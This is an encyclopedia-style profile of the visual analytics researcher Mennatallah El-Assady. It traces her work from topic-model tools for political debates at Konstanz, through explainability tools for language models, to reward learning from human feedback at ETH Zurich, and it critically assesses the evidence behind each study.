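# Mennatallah El-Assady: career and research from Konstanz to ETH Zurich

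## Konstanz and Ontario Tech: political debates, topic models and the doctorate, 2012–2023

Mennatallah El-Assady, also known as Menna El-Assady, is a computer scientist who builds interactive graphics that let people inspect, question and correct machine learning models. She is a tenure-track assistant professor at ETH Zurich, where she leads the Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation (IVIA) lab.

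In El-Assady's field, visual analytics, people and algorithms analyse data together through interactive graphics. An algorithm sorts or summarises more material than anyone could read, a person studies the result and changes a grouping or a setting, and the algorithm runs again with that change. Daniel Keim's group at the University of Konstanz in southern Germany, where El-Assady trained, describes itself on the university's *Visual Analytics* page as one of the field's founding groups.

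Much of El-Assady's work up to her doctorate concerned topic models, algorithms that group a collection of texts by theme, based on which words occur together. A topic model typically reduces each text to word counts and returns each theme as a ranked list of keywords, such as "tax, income, firms", which the reader has to interpret. The most common type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of themes and estimates the mixture statistically. Users must choose the number of topics beforehand, and a small change in the settings can rearrange the whole result for no reason they can see. Explainable AI, meaning methods that show people how or why a model produced its output, is one response to this problem. El-Assady wanted scholars who do not program to see why a topic model had grouped their texts as it did, and to correct it where they knew better.

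### Two universities and a project on political argument

El-Assady's earliest publication with Keim listed by DBVIS, his data analysis and visualisation group, is a 2012 workshop paper on combining Twitter with online news. In 2013 she was on a Konstanz team that won an award in the VAST Challenge, a visual analytics competition, for predicting film ratings and box-office takings. Her 2015 master's thesis at Konstanz was on a topic model for conversations among several people.

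Keim and Christopher Collins supervised her doctorate. Collins directs vialab, a visualisation laboratory at Ontario Tech University in Canada. From 2016 on, her papers list both Konstanz and Ontario Tech as affiliations. She completed half of the doctorate at each university, according to ETH Zurich's *How human and artificial intelligence can augment one another*, a portrait from when she had just become a fellow of the ETH AI Center. Konstanz examined the dissertation on 23 January 2023.

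Much of El-Assady's early research was part of VisArgue, a Konstanz project that brought computer scientists together with the political scientists Katharina Holzinger and Valentin Gold and the linguist Miriam Butt. The project studied deliberation, political debate in which participants give reasons and look for agreement. Researchers on deliberation mostly coded transcripts by hand, which was slow and hard for others to reproduce. The linguists contributed rules that use connecting words to identify reasons, conclusions and signs of a speaker's stance. *Interactive Visual Analysis of Transcribed Multi-Party Discourse* (El-Assady, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2017) presented the resulting system to computational linguists.

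One part of that system, *ConToVi* (2016) by El-Assady, Gold and colleagues, shows how speakers move between topics. It arranges the topics of a conversation around the edge of a circle, with longer segments for larger topics. A topic model gives every utterance a degree of membership in every topic, which determines how strongly each topic pulls the utterance towards it. An utterance wholly about taxes lands near the tax segment, and one that mixes taxes and schools lands between the two. Each speaker is shown as a coloured dot that jumps to the position of their latest utterance, trails a line behind it and fades when they stop speaking. In another view, the utterances drift to the edge and pile up under their main topic, with the earliest outermost, so the history of the debate stays visible during the animation.

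A known weakness of the layout is that an utterance about two topics on opposite sides of the circle is pulled equally toward both and ends up in the middle, where it looks the same as an utterance about nothing in particular. The designers partly addressed this by placing similar topics side by side and adding an optional small ring to each dot that shows the utterance's similarity to every topic.

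Two political scientists tried ConToVi on transcripts of the arbitration over Stuttgart 21, a disputed railway project (about 6,000 utterances by 60 speakers), and of the 2012 debates between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. One expected the Stuttgart arbitrator, Heiner Geißler, to steer the talks, and found several moments when he changed the topic and the active speakers followed. The other expected each camp to push its own topics but could not confirm this at the group level. Both had advised on the tool's requirements, and one had helped design it. The case study shows that specialists could use ConToVi to pursue their own questions, but nobody analysed the same transcripts without it, so it is unclear whether a careful reading would have given them different answers.

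### The Trump–Clinton debates

El-Assady drew public attention with an analysis of the three televised debates between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016. According to a later ETH Zurich portrait, El-Assady's animated bubbles reveal that Trump dominated the agenda and forced Clinton and the moderator to follow. The original analysis, *Visual Analysis and Exploration of the 2016 US Presidential Debates* (El-Assady and Gold), is more mixed and uses four tools. ConToVi shows the movement of the speakers, a second tool marks stretches of text in which a word is unusually dense, and a prototype compares each turn with earlier ones. The fourth tool draws a network of the people, places and concepts that speakers mention close together. *NEREx* (El-Assady, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2017) also applies it to these transcripts.

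ConToVi's picture of the first debate is closest to the portrait's summary. Trump's path runs through all the topics, Clinton's covers less ground, and the moderator's stays in a small area. Even in that debate, Clinton dominated some subjects, including the fight against ISIS. El-Assady and Gold also noticed that Trump had many long utterances and Clinton many very short ones, and inferred that others often interrupted her. That is plausible, but many short utterances could also mean that she often interjected.

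In the second and third debates both candidates touched most topics, and El-Assady and Gold saw "only marginal differences" between them. The prototype showed that the moderators firmly controlled the second debate. In the third, after a question that quoted WikiLeaks on open borders, Clinton changed the subject to the Russian government's part in the leaks and asked where Trump stood on Vladimir Putin. The moderator let him answer. A claim that one speaker forced the others to follow needs evidence of who switched topics first in each debate. One of the political scientists had looked for this evidence in the Obama–Romney transcripts and found that Romney more often switched first. The published findings on Trump and Clinton include no count of who switched first.

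According to ETH Zurich, the analysis led several American universities to invite El-Assady to lecture and the Swiss Data Science Center to approach her about a similar program for Swiss-German parliamentary debates.

### A dissertation for four kinds of user

A political scientist who distrusts a topic model needs a different explanation from an engineer who wants to repair one. El-Assady (2023) builds on this difference in *Levels of Explainability for Human-AI Interaction in Visual Text Analytics*, which the university put online in March 2026. She assumes that all users share the tasks of understanding a model, diagnosing its faults and refining it, and she arranges the users along a spectrum of three "Explainability Spaces". Machine learning experts work in the Model Space, where the display shows the steps of the algorithm. Domain experts, who know the subject of the texts, work at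 the opposite end in the Semantic Space, with words and concepts only. The Input-Output Space lies between them and serves model analysts, who are more interested in the model, and domain analysts, who are more interested in the meaning of the texts.

She offers one technique for each of the four groups, all already published in 2018 and 2019. For domain experts, *Semantic Concept Spaces* (El-Assady, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2019) maps a collection's vocabulary using embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. Experts can regroup words on the map, which changes the relations between words that the topic model uses. Six participants used the technique in a refinement task, and the researchers found that the topic models improved, based on eight quality measures and the judgments of four independent annotators.

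ThreadReconstructor (2018), a tool for model analysts, infers which earlier contribution each reply in a conversation answers. It combines machine learning models with the analyst's own rules and queries. It shows every candidate link, including those the model rejected, so that the analyst can find the source of an error and adjust the model.

The other two techniques address the same problem. The first requires only judgements about texts from the user, and the second exposes the algorithm to the user while it runs.

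### Progressive learning: choosing between two models

In *Progressive Learning of Topic Modeling Parameters* (2018), El-Assady, Sevastjanova and colleagues start from the observation that a scholar may not know what numerical weight to give adjectives but can tell at once which of two keyword lists better describes a speech. According to vialab, the paper received an honorable mention for best paper.

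The program first measures how unevenly each class of words (nouns, verbs, proper names and so on) is spread over the documents. Classes that vary more help to tell documents apart, so they get a higher starting weight. It then runs two topic models with different settings and displays them on the left and right of the screen. The analyst opens a document, sees the topic that each model has assigned to it, and moves a slider with five positions towards the better one. Behind the slider is a simple scoring rule:

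- a keyword that appears only in the preferred topic gains 3 points;
- a keyword that appears in both topics gains 2, because it receives the reward of 3 and the penalty of 1 together;
- a keyword that appears only in the rejected topic loses 1.

The outermost slider positions double these amounts, and the middle position changes nothing. The analyst can also promote or penalise any single word directly.

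Four invented utterances show the effect: (A) "A lower tax on small firms creates jobs." (B) "Families need relief from the income tax." (C) "Nurses are leaving our hospitals." (D) "Patients wait months for relief from pain." Suppose the left model groups B and D because both contain "relief", with the keywords "relief, months, tax", and leaves A and C as the other topic. The right model groups A and B under "tax, firms, income", and C and D under "hospitals, nurses, patients". The analyst judges B and then D, and moves the slider one step to the right each time.

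| Keyword | After judging B | After judging D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| firms, income | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| hospitals, nurses, patients | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| relief, months | −1 | −1 | −2 |

At the end of the round, the program averages the slider positions. The right-hand model has won, so the program keeps it unchanged as a fixed point of comparison. It discards the left-hand model, moves that model's word-class weights 40 per cent of the way towards the winner's, and computes a new model from the rescored words. "Relief" now counts for less, which weakens the accidental link between income tax and pain. If later judgements push the word's score to zero or below, the program drops it from the next model. The analyst then starts another round with the winner and the new model.

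In the evaluation, six experts, two each from political science, linguistics and computer science, attended two-hour sessions and spent one hour of each improving a topic model of the second Obama–Romney debate of 2012. Three annotators from linguistics then rated how well each topic in the first and last model from every session matched an accepted list of the debate's themes. The models were unlabelled and in random order. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating rose from 2.31 for the first models to 3.68 for the last. The program's measure of uncertainty fell for all six participants, by an average of 35.3 per cent.

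The two measures agree, but the blind rating is stronger evidence because the scoring rule rewards the same keywords that the uncertainty measure depends on. No comparison group spent the same hour tuning LDA in the usual way, so the gain may have come from the expert attention rather than from this method in particular. El-Assady and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the experimental power for a statistically reliable claim. A study of six people working on one transcript can show that specialists can learn the tool and that their models tend to improve, but not how much the models would improve for other users or longer texts.

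### Speculative execution: previewing a correction

In progressive learning, the analyst sees the models' output but not the procedure that produced it. In *Visual Analytics for Topic Model Optimization based on User-Steerable Speculative Execution* (2018), El-Assady, Sperrle and colleagues made the procedure visible, which required an algorithm simple enough to follow. They used an Incremental Hierarchical Topic Model, an approach El-Assady had already written her master's thesis on. The model builds a tree one document at a time. Each new document starts at the root, and the program compares it with the current branch and that branch's immediate offshoots. If an offshoot is more similar, the document moves down to it and the comparison repeats; otherwise, the document stays where it is. Unlike LDA, the model always builds the same tree from the same documents in the same order, and an animation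 lets the analyst watch every step.

The analyst can prepare the tree with a "backbone", a list of expected topics and their keywords. A backbone topic remains empty if no document matches it, so the analyst cannot add a theme that the texts lack.

An early mistake in such a tree can cause errors in everything that comes after it. The program recalculates quality measures after each insertion and halts when most of the displayed measures have dropped by more than five per cent or when any one of them is falling at an increasing rate. In a test against points people marked by hand, two thirds of the program's alarms were correct, and it detected three quarters of the marked points.

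What follows the halt borrows its name from computer engineering, where a processor carries out instructions ahead of time in case it needs them. The program makes copies of the tree and applies a different correction to each. There are six:

- combine the most similar topics;
- redistribute the documents of the worst topic;
- redistribute topics with three documents or fewer;
- reinsert documents that fit their topic badly;
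- split the largest topic;
- remove long chains of nearly empty branches.

Each copy, along with an uncorrected one, then processes the next ten documents. The analyst can browse the results to see which branches would vanish or merge and how the measures would change, then accept one of them or continue without a correction.

Thirteen people took part in three studies. In the first, three political scientists scored the results of four topic models from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced them. The new algorithm averaged 8.0, well above LDA's 5.7 but only slightly above the 7.7 of the best established rival, which scored slightly higher on news articles. These results support the team's modest conclusion that a model people can follow need not be worse.

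In the second study, six experts, again two from each of the three disciplines, had an hour to improve a model of the 2012 debate. All six thought their model had improved, even where some measures had declined. One computer scientist said at first that he would trust the system's recommendations over his own intuition. As he learned how the algorithm worked, he grew more sceptical and began to check the recommendations against what he knew of the debate.

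The third study produced the most interesting result of the dissertation period. A specialist in topic modelling prepared six versions of the model for each of three collections: with and without a backbone, and in each case with no corrections, with the program's top-rated correction accepted automatically every time, or with corrections that the specialist chose. Four annotators, two experts and two novices, ranked the six from best to worst. These are the averages for the versions with a backbone:

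| Corrections | Average rank (1 is best) | Gain on the program's quality measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the specialist | 1.00 | 67.72% |
| None | 3.00 | 67.01% |
| Automatic | 3.83 | 91.75% |

Automatic correction improved the measures most, but on average the annotators ranked it below the uncorrected model. The order of preference was the same for the versions without a backbone. For the presidential debate with a backbone, however, the automatic version ranked slightly better than the uncorrected one (2.75 against 3.0), so El-Assady and colleagues overstate the result when they write that annotators consistently ranked the automatic versions lower. Every annotator ranked the supervised version first for every collection.

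El-Assady has said that "Together, humans and computers perform better than they would on their own." In this study, a person who chose among the machine's proposals did better than the machine alone, but the study supports only half of her claim because it did not test a person grouping the texts unaided. One specialist made all the choices, and another might have chosen less well.

The two sets of sessions also do not test the Explainability Spaces, the idea that organises the dissertation. El-Assady assigns progressive learning to domain analysts and speculative execution to machine learning experts, but both studies recruited the same mixture of political scientists, linguists and computer scientists. A test would give each group its own tool and one designed for another group, and compare the results. El-Assady concludes that tailoring interfaces in this way can improve problem-solving,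 but the evaluations of these two techniques are stronger evidence that each tool is useful than that tailoring helps.

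## Explaining language models: the move to the ETH AI Center and the work that followed, from 2019

From 2019 on, El-Assady worked increasingly on explaining neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. A person could learn to follow the algorithms behind her topic-model tools, but neural networks are harder to inspect because they compute their answers from a very large set of numerical weights learned in training. A single weight rarely has an identifiable meaning.

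### explAIner: understanding, diagnosing and refining a model

In *explAIner* (2019), Spinner, Schlegel, Hanna Schäfer and colleagues described work on a neural network as a loop of three tasks: understanding the model, diagnosing its faults and refining it. They built the loop into TensorBoard, a program that many developers already used to monitor their networks. El-Assady's dissertation later used the same three tasks.

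To understand a model, the user explores a diagram of it and reads short encyclopedia-style entries about its parts. To diagnose it, the user picks from a set of tools called "explainers". One, LIME, fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour around a single input and uses it to estimate which parts of that input mattered most. Others chart the weights in one part of the network. For refinement, the program recommends changes based on rules of thumb, and the changed model goes through the loop again. In the team's demonstration, a network misread a handwritten seven. The program suggested adding layers that detect local patterns in an image, and after the change two explainers showed the network focusing on the relevant strokes.

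Nine people tried the system for about an hour each: two novices, two people who used models in their research and five developers. They all liked a feature that stored their findings as cards, and half thought the system too complex for beginners. Several did not trust the explainers, which was reasonable because an explanation is itself the output of an algorithm. The team proposed a further layer of "meta-explanations" to show how each explainer had reached its result. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether the loop led anyone to a better model.

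### The fellowship

El-Assady became a postdoctoral fellow of the ETH AI Center before Konstanz examined her dissertation in January 2023. An undated ETH Zurich portrait describes her, at 31, as newly appointed. *Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021) still lists her at Konstanz in August 2021, and *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) lists her at the ETH AI Center a year later. She had probably started by spring 2022, because the portrait describes a spring semester that has just begun. She may have started a year earlier, since affiliations on papers often lag behind a move and the portrait mentions her almost nine years in language analysis, a field in which she first published in 2012.

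She applied because the center's researchers used AI in so many areas. One of her ideas was to analyse the arguments circulating in social media echo chambers, as a defence against fake news. In that first spring semester she taught an elective lecture for computer science students. According to the portrait, her interest in visualisation dates from childhood. At seven she could not read sheet music until she gave each note its own colour, and she learned only later that she had a form of dyslexia.

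### How BERT represents a word in context

Early language models gave each word a single embedding, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about loans as in one about a river. BERT, which Google released in 2018, computes a new embedding for every occurrence of a word. The standard version does this in 12 layers, each producing 768 numbers per word. The 2021 study examined how strongly BERT adjusts different kinds of words to their context.

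It used a measure that Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, had introduced. The self-similarity of a word is the average cosine similarity between its embeddings in different sentences. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when they are the same. For a word w with n occurrences, in any one layer:

SelfSim(w) = Σ cos(wⱼ, wₖ) / (n² − n), summed over all j ≠ k

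Suppose "bank" occurs twice in sentences about money and once in a sentence about a river. The two money occurrences have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the river occurrence. The sum counts every pair in both directions, so it is 2 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 3.0. Dividing by 3² − 3 = 6 gives a self-similarity of 0.5. A word that BERT represented identically in every sentence would score 1.

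A score means little without a baseline, because embeddings of unrelated words can also point in similar directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, Ethayarajh found that two random words had almost perfect similarity on average. He therefore subtracted the average for random words in a layer from each score in that layer. The subtraction affects comparisons between layers but not the ranking of words within a layer.

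Sevastjanova and colleagues calculated the scores for 496 words from 800 sentences, mostly news text. Their tool draws a map of the words for each of the 12 layers, stacks the maps and connects each word's positions with a line, so an analyst can see which words move together. Linguists distinguish content words, such as "tsunami", from function words, such as "the", and place many words in between. The team used linguistic theory to predict how much each group should depend on context.

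BERT matched the predictions at both ends of this range. Self-similarity stayed high for words with one meaning, such as "attorney", but was low for words with several unrelated meanings, such as "set", and for prepositions and articles. In the middle of the range, BERT adjusted modal verbs ("must", "should"), quantifiers ("some", "every") and adverbs of time ("now", "yesterday") less than predicted. The team concluded that BERT fails to capture words that are partly content and partly function.

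That conclusion depends on simple predictions, based on rating each group "high" or "low" on three criteria. Prepositions, modal verbs and quantifiers have identical ratings on all three, yet only the prepositions behaved as expected. The criteria therefore cannot explain the difference, which the team left to future work. The team's follow-up, *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022), found that numbers depend little on context, while common function words depend on it more than expected in the upper layers.

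*LayerFlow* (2025) developed the stacked maps further. It shows how clusters of words change from one layer to the next and, unlike the original maps, marks where the map may be unreliable. Reducing 768 numbers to two coordinates inevitably distorts some distances, so two words can appear close on the map when they are not close in the model.

### A model that seemed to lose gender

The 2022 paper on model adaptation shows that measurements of embeddings can easily mislead. It concerns adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. Other researchers had trained an adapter to remove gender bias from BERT. Most of their tests showed it worked, but a standard test of word associations suggested it had reversed the bias. Sevastjanova and colleagues saw the same pattern. With the adapter, country names and most personal names, including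 male ones, moved closer to female pronouns.

The association test feeds BERT isolated words, although it learned from full sentences. When the researchers instead averaged each word's embeddings over up to 300 sentences from Yelp reviews, the reversal disappeared. Ordinary BERT placed names nearer to pronouns of the same gender. With the adapter, names and pronouns no longer separated by gender, so the adapter seemed to have removed the concept of gender along with the bias.

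Gender information can remain in an embedding's 768 numbers without showing up in average similarities or on a flat map. Training a small classifier to predict gender from the embeddings would be a stronger test, and the two language researchers who carried out the case study suggested adding such classifiers. Both also co-wrote the paper, so their praise for the tool is weak evidence of its value.

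### The rationalization trap

Suppose an explainer highlights the word "not" in a film review that a model has classified as negative. A reader will probably conclude that the model understood the negation, but it may only have learned that "not" is common in negative reviews. Rita Sevastjanova and El-Assady named this kind of mistake in a 2022 workshop paper, *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* People make it because they know how they use language and assume the model works the same way.

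Two of El-Assady's later tools address this problem. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrongly credit a model with understanding what its text means, and the tool shows the alternatives the model had at each step. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) warns that fluent text gives a false sense of comprehension, and the tool shows where a model's answers contradict each other. Neither team measured whether its tool made people less likely to be misled.

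### generAItor: the tree behind a sentence

A language model produces a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure chooses among them. generAItor displays one such procedure, beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable continuations at each step.

For example, a search might keep the two most probable continuations of "The train" at each step. The model gives "was" a probability of 0.6 and "had" 0.4. After "was", the best options are "late" (0.5) and "full" (0.3). After "had", the best is "left" (0.9). Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives 0.30 for "was late", 0.18 for "was full" and 0.36 for "had left". The search drops "was full", and "The train had left" now ranks first, even though "had" started with the lower probability. An ordinary interface would show only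 the top-ranked sentence.

generAItor draws the whole tree, with thicker lines for more probable steps and dotted lines where the text repeats itself. The user can follow another branch, rewrite a word or retrain the model on a preferred sentence. In a demonstration with GPT-2, the most probable text about the United States got stuck at "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". The second branch escaped the loop with "from all over the globe".

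The tool can also grow several trees from prompts that differ in one word. GPT-2 completed such prompts with John becoming a lawyer after his degree and Jessica a nurse, a stereotype that earlier tests had found. Those tests usually look for a word at a fixed position in a sentence. The trees continued past that position and showed the model adding doubts about the chosen career, which prompted the linguist using the tool to ask why each had not become a doctor. GPT-2 generated the explanations that John was a man of God and that Jessica was afraid of the consequences of her actions. A few sentences from one old model can suggest a hypothesis, but Spinner and colleagues agree that it would need statistical tests.

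Six people without expertise in language models used generAItor to write a short article, in sessions of 15 to 25 minutes. They all found the tool easy to use, and the tree helped them spot repetition, but they disliked the manual effort. Four computational linguists explored how two versions of a larger model, RedPajama, handled negation and bias. Two of them kept inventing new prompts, while the other two needed more guidance.

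The team tested retraining separately. Before retraining, GPT-2 ranked "deaf" 1,964th among the possible endings of "After you've watched this movie, you'll be", with a probability of 0.000012. After four training steps on the sentence, "deaf" ranked first, with a probability of 0.315. A user can therefore change a small model with very little data, although learning one sentence is much less than learning a writer's style.

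Spinner and colleagues argue that the tree neither leaves out important information nor encourages false rationalization, because it represents the search directly. One of the linguists disputed the first claim, saying that showing only the top few continuations is misleading when many are about equally probable. The second claim is also too strong, because the tree shows which continuations survived but not why the model found them probable. Users can still supply a human reason, as Spinner and colleagues do when they interpret the sentence about Jessica as "the model's assumptions about a female person's fears".

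### RELIC: checking a model against itself

Probabilities of single words have another weakness, which came up when Cheng and colleagues interviewed five people before designing RELIC. A low probability may mean that the model is unsure of a fact, or only that "footballer" and "football player" were competing. RELIC therefore compares meanings. It asks the model the same question many times, on the assumption that invented details will vary from answer to answer, and proceeds as follows:

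1. A language model breaks the main answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish".
2. It turns each claim into a question: "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
3. A second model looks for a reply to that question in every other answer.
4. A third model groups replies with the same meaning, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", and determines whether each group supports or contradicts the claim.

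The main answer then appears with small bars above its key terms, blue for support and orange for contradiction. An empty bar means the other answers do not mention the point. Clicking a term shows the alternatives and the sentences they come from. Users can also edit the text and have it checked again.

Ten people used RELIC to check a biography written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, about Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. All of them edited the text. When the model's answers disagreed about his birthplace but named only towns in Massachusetts, two participants gave only the state. Participants disagreed about claims that most answers did not mention. Some deleted them, and others kept them unless something contradicted them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated ease of use at 5.7 on average but their confidence in using the system at 4.6. Nobody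 did the same task without RELIC, so the study cannot show that it made their corrections more accurate.

The evidence for the underlying signal is better. The researchers took 338 biographies in which human annotators had already marked each claim as true or false, and generated 20 further answers for each. In the InstructGPT biographies, the other answers supported true claims 56 per cent of the time and false claims 16 per cent of the time. When a true and a false claim from the same biography were compared, the true one had the higher score about 86 per cent of the time. The figure was 76 per cent for ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and both models are now out of date.

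RELIC's main limitation, with older and newer models alike, is that an error looks well supported if the model repeats it in every answer. The bar is then solid blue, and asking the model more often only adds to the apparent support. Cheng and colleagues examined the highest-scoring claims labelled false. Annotators had mislabelled many that were true, which left 91 real errors from InstructGPT and 37 from ChatGPT. In 40 of the 91, InstructGPT had described the wrong person. Others were outdated facts, such as a footballer's former club, or wrong numbers, such as calling Takeo Miki Japan's 41st prime minister instead of its 66th. Three of the ten participants asked for evidence from outside sources, which would directly address the problem of repeated errors.

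Such errors can also damage users' trust. For *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, including El-Assady, had people bet on whether a system's answers were correct. A few confidently wrong answers were enough to reduce their trust, which did not easily recover.

### CafGa: letting users choose what to explain

Another way to explain an answer is to estimate how much each part of the input influenced it, as LIME does. For long texts, scoring every word separately is slow and misses meanings that depend on several words together. *SyntaxShap* (2024), by Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, uses grammar to decide which words to test as a group. *CafGa* (2025), by Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, instead lets users divide a text into phrases, sentences or any other segments and see how much each one influenced the answer.

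Participants in CafGa's user study rated its explanations as more useful than those of two fully automatic methods. These ratings are evidence of comprehensibility, or how well the intended audience can understand an explanation, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what happens inside the model. People may well prefer an explanation that follows their own division of the text, which is how the rationalization trap works. CafGa therefore also plots how the model's output changes as the program deletes or inserts segments in order of their supposed importance. If removing the "most important" segments barely affects the output, the explanation is wrong.

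## The IVIA lab at ETH Zurich: human feedback, guidance and AI agents, from 2023

In September 2023 the ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL, appointed El-Assady tenure-track assistant professor of computer science. In its announcement, *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2023), the board wrote that her methods contribute to explainable, robust and versatile AI, and that her appointment strengthens the department in information visualisation. It also cited the EuroVis Early Career Researcher Award, which she won that year. In 2024 she received the Significant New Researcher Award of the visualisation conference IEEE VIS, according to the profile *Menna El-Assady* by SNF Nostos.

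Intelligence augmentation, the second half of her lab's name, means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. In a profile, the Swedish research network ELLIIT describes her as particularly interested in co-adaptation, in which a person and a system each change their behaviour in response to the other.

Several of her main collaborators had worked with her before her appointment. Rita Sevastjanova, who led much of the work on embeddings, now also works with her on ambiguous requests and AI agents. Yannick Metz, who moved from Konstanz to ETH, and Raphaël Baur study how machines learn from human feedback. Furui Cheng, first author of RELIC, works on interfaces for judging model answers. Robin Chan works on ambiguity and Tobias Stähle on agents. She also studies guidance with Fabian Sperrle and Davide Ceneda, who are outside the lab.

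### A four-part agenda

El-Assady set out her research programme in a 2026 talk, *Humans, Machines, and the Space Between*. Every modern profession depends on precision tools, she argued, but the tools with which people and AI work together are still blunt. She called for finer instruments of four kinds:

- **Inspection** shows what a model has learned and how it arrives at an output, as LayerFlow, generAItor and RELIC do in different ways.
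- **Steering** lets people correct a model through feedback.
- **Accompaniment** concerns timing, or when a system should step in and when it should leave the person alone.
- **Grounding** turns tacit knowledge, which people have but have not put into words, into explicit records that others can check.

Her main principle is "minimal feedback for maximal gain", meaning that a small effort by the person should greatly improve the result. She also argued for "productive friction", because "full speed in the wrong direction is just a faster way to fail". These ideas are in tension, since friction takes people's time. Across its experiments, the lab studies how much effort to ask of people and how much that effort improves the result.

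### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Much of the work on steering concerns reward models. A reward model learns from human judgements to score the behaviour of another model, and developers then train that other model to score well. Usually, a person compares two answers, or two clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one without rating either.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects such choices to hidden scores. If A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

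P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))]

The number β describes how consistently people choose the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never choose the one with the lower reward. With β = 1 and rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives e² / (e² + e) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time.

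Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable. If someone picks A, as expected, the gap between the two rewards widens slightly. If someone picks B, the gap narrows by a larger amount, because the model had given B a probability of only 27 per cent.

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73 per cent. A comparison therefore cannot show whether both answers are good or both are bad. Other kinds of feedback can supply information that comparisons leave out.

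### Learning from more than comparisons

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presented an interface for collecting five kinds of feedback on an agent's behaviour. Users can rate an episode with a slider, drag several episodes into order of preference, correct a bad action, demonstrate a better one or mark features that matter. The program translates all of this into one format for training reward models. The team wanted researchers to use it to measure how feedback quality depends on the task, the person's knowledge and the effort required. Most existing methods relied on assumptions about this.

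Metz, Geiszl and colleagues next simulated human feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). They used ten simulated environments with known rewards, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving tasks. They used these rewards and expert agents to generate six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. They then trained a reward model on each type and used each model to train agents.

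Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice. The two descriptive types generally did best, but the simulation gave each description the true average reward of its group, which a person would rarely know. The team acknowledged that such feedback is hard to collect in practice.

The experiments also showed that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well agents trained with it perform. Agents learning to control a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance even though their learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true ones. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the performance was disappointing.

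Metz and colleagues combined the six types by averaging the scores of the separate reward models. In one environment the average did as well as the best single type, but in another it did no better than a typical one. One likely reason is that separately trained models score on different scales.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, replaced the averaging with a single reward function R that has to account for all the feedback together:

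p(R | feedback) ∝ p(R) × p(comparisons | R) × p(demonstrations | R) × p(ratings | R) × p(stops | R)

A candidate for R is more credible the more probable it makes the feedback that people gave. Each type of feedback has its own formula for this probability. Comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for demonstrations assumes that experts mostly choose actions that lead to more reward later. For ratings, the method learns how much total reward separates one grade from the next. The formula for stops assumes that a supervisor becomes more likely to interrupt the agent as its mistakes add up. Calculating the result exactly would take too long, so a neural network approximates it and gives an uncertainty with each estimated reward.

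The team tested the method on three small grid worlds and three standard control problems: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In the table, a score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Best single type | All four types |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 (stops) | 100.0 |
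| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 (comparisons) | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 100.0 (ratings) | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 93.5 |

The combination beat the best single type only in the grids, where it had the advantage of receiving the full amount of feedback of all four types. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount, a single informative type often did better than a mixture in the grids. In the control problems, mixtures matched or beat the best single type. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from the amount of feedback rather than its variety.

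A better reason to combine types of feedback is that nobody knows in advance which one will suit a task. Every single type scored below 50 in at least one environment, while the combination never scored below 93. The new method also clearly improved on averaging, which scored only 54.9 in the cliff grid, 47.3 in the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander. In two of the grids, the combination kept at least 90 per cent of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than the method assumed. Unreliable demonstrations cut the score to between 38 and 50 per cent of its normal level.

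The 2025 and 2026 experiments used only simulated feedback. The methods have not yet been tested with feedback from people who are tired, biased or inconsistent.

### DxHF: comparing answers claim by claim

A chatbot's reward model depends on people who read two long answers and choose between them. Many skim, forget one answer while reading the other, or miss a difference. *DxHF* (2025), by Shi, Cheng and colleagues, changes how the two answers appear on the screen. It was a collaboration with Aalto University in Finland and KTH in Stockholm.

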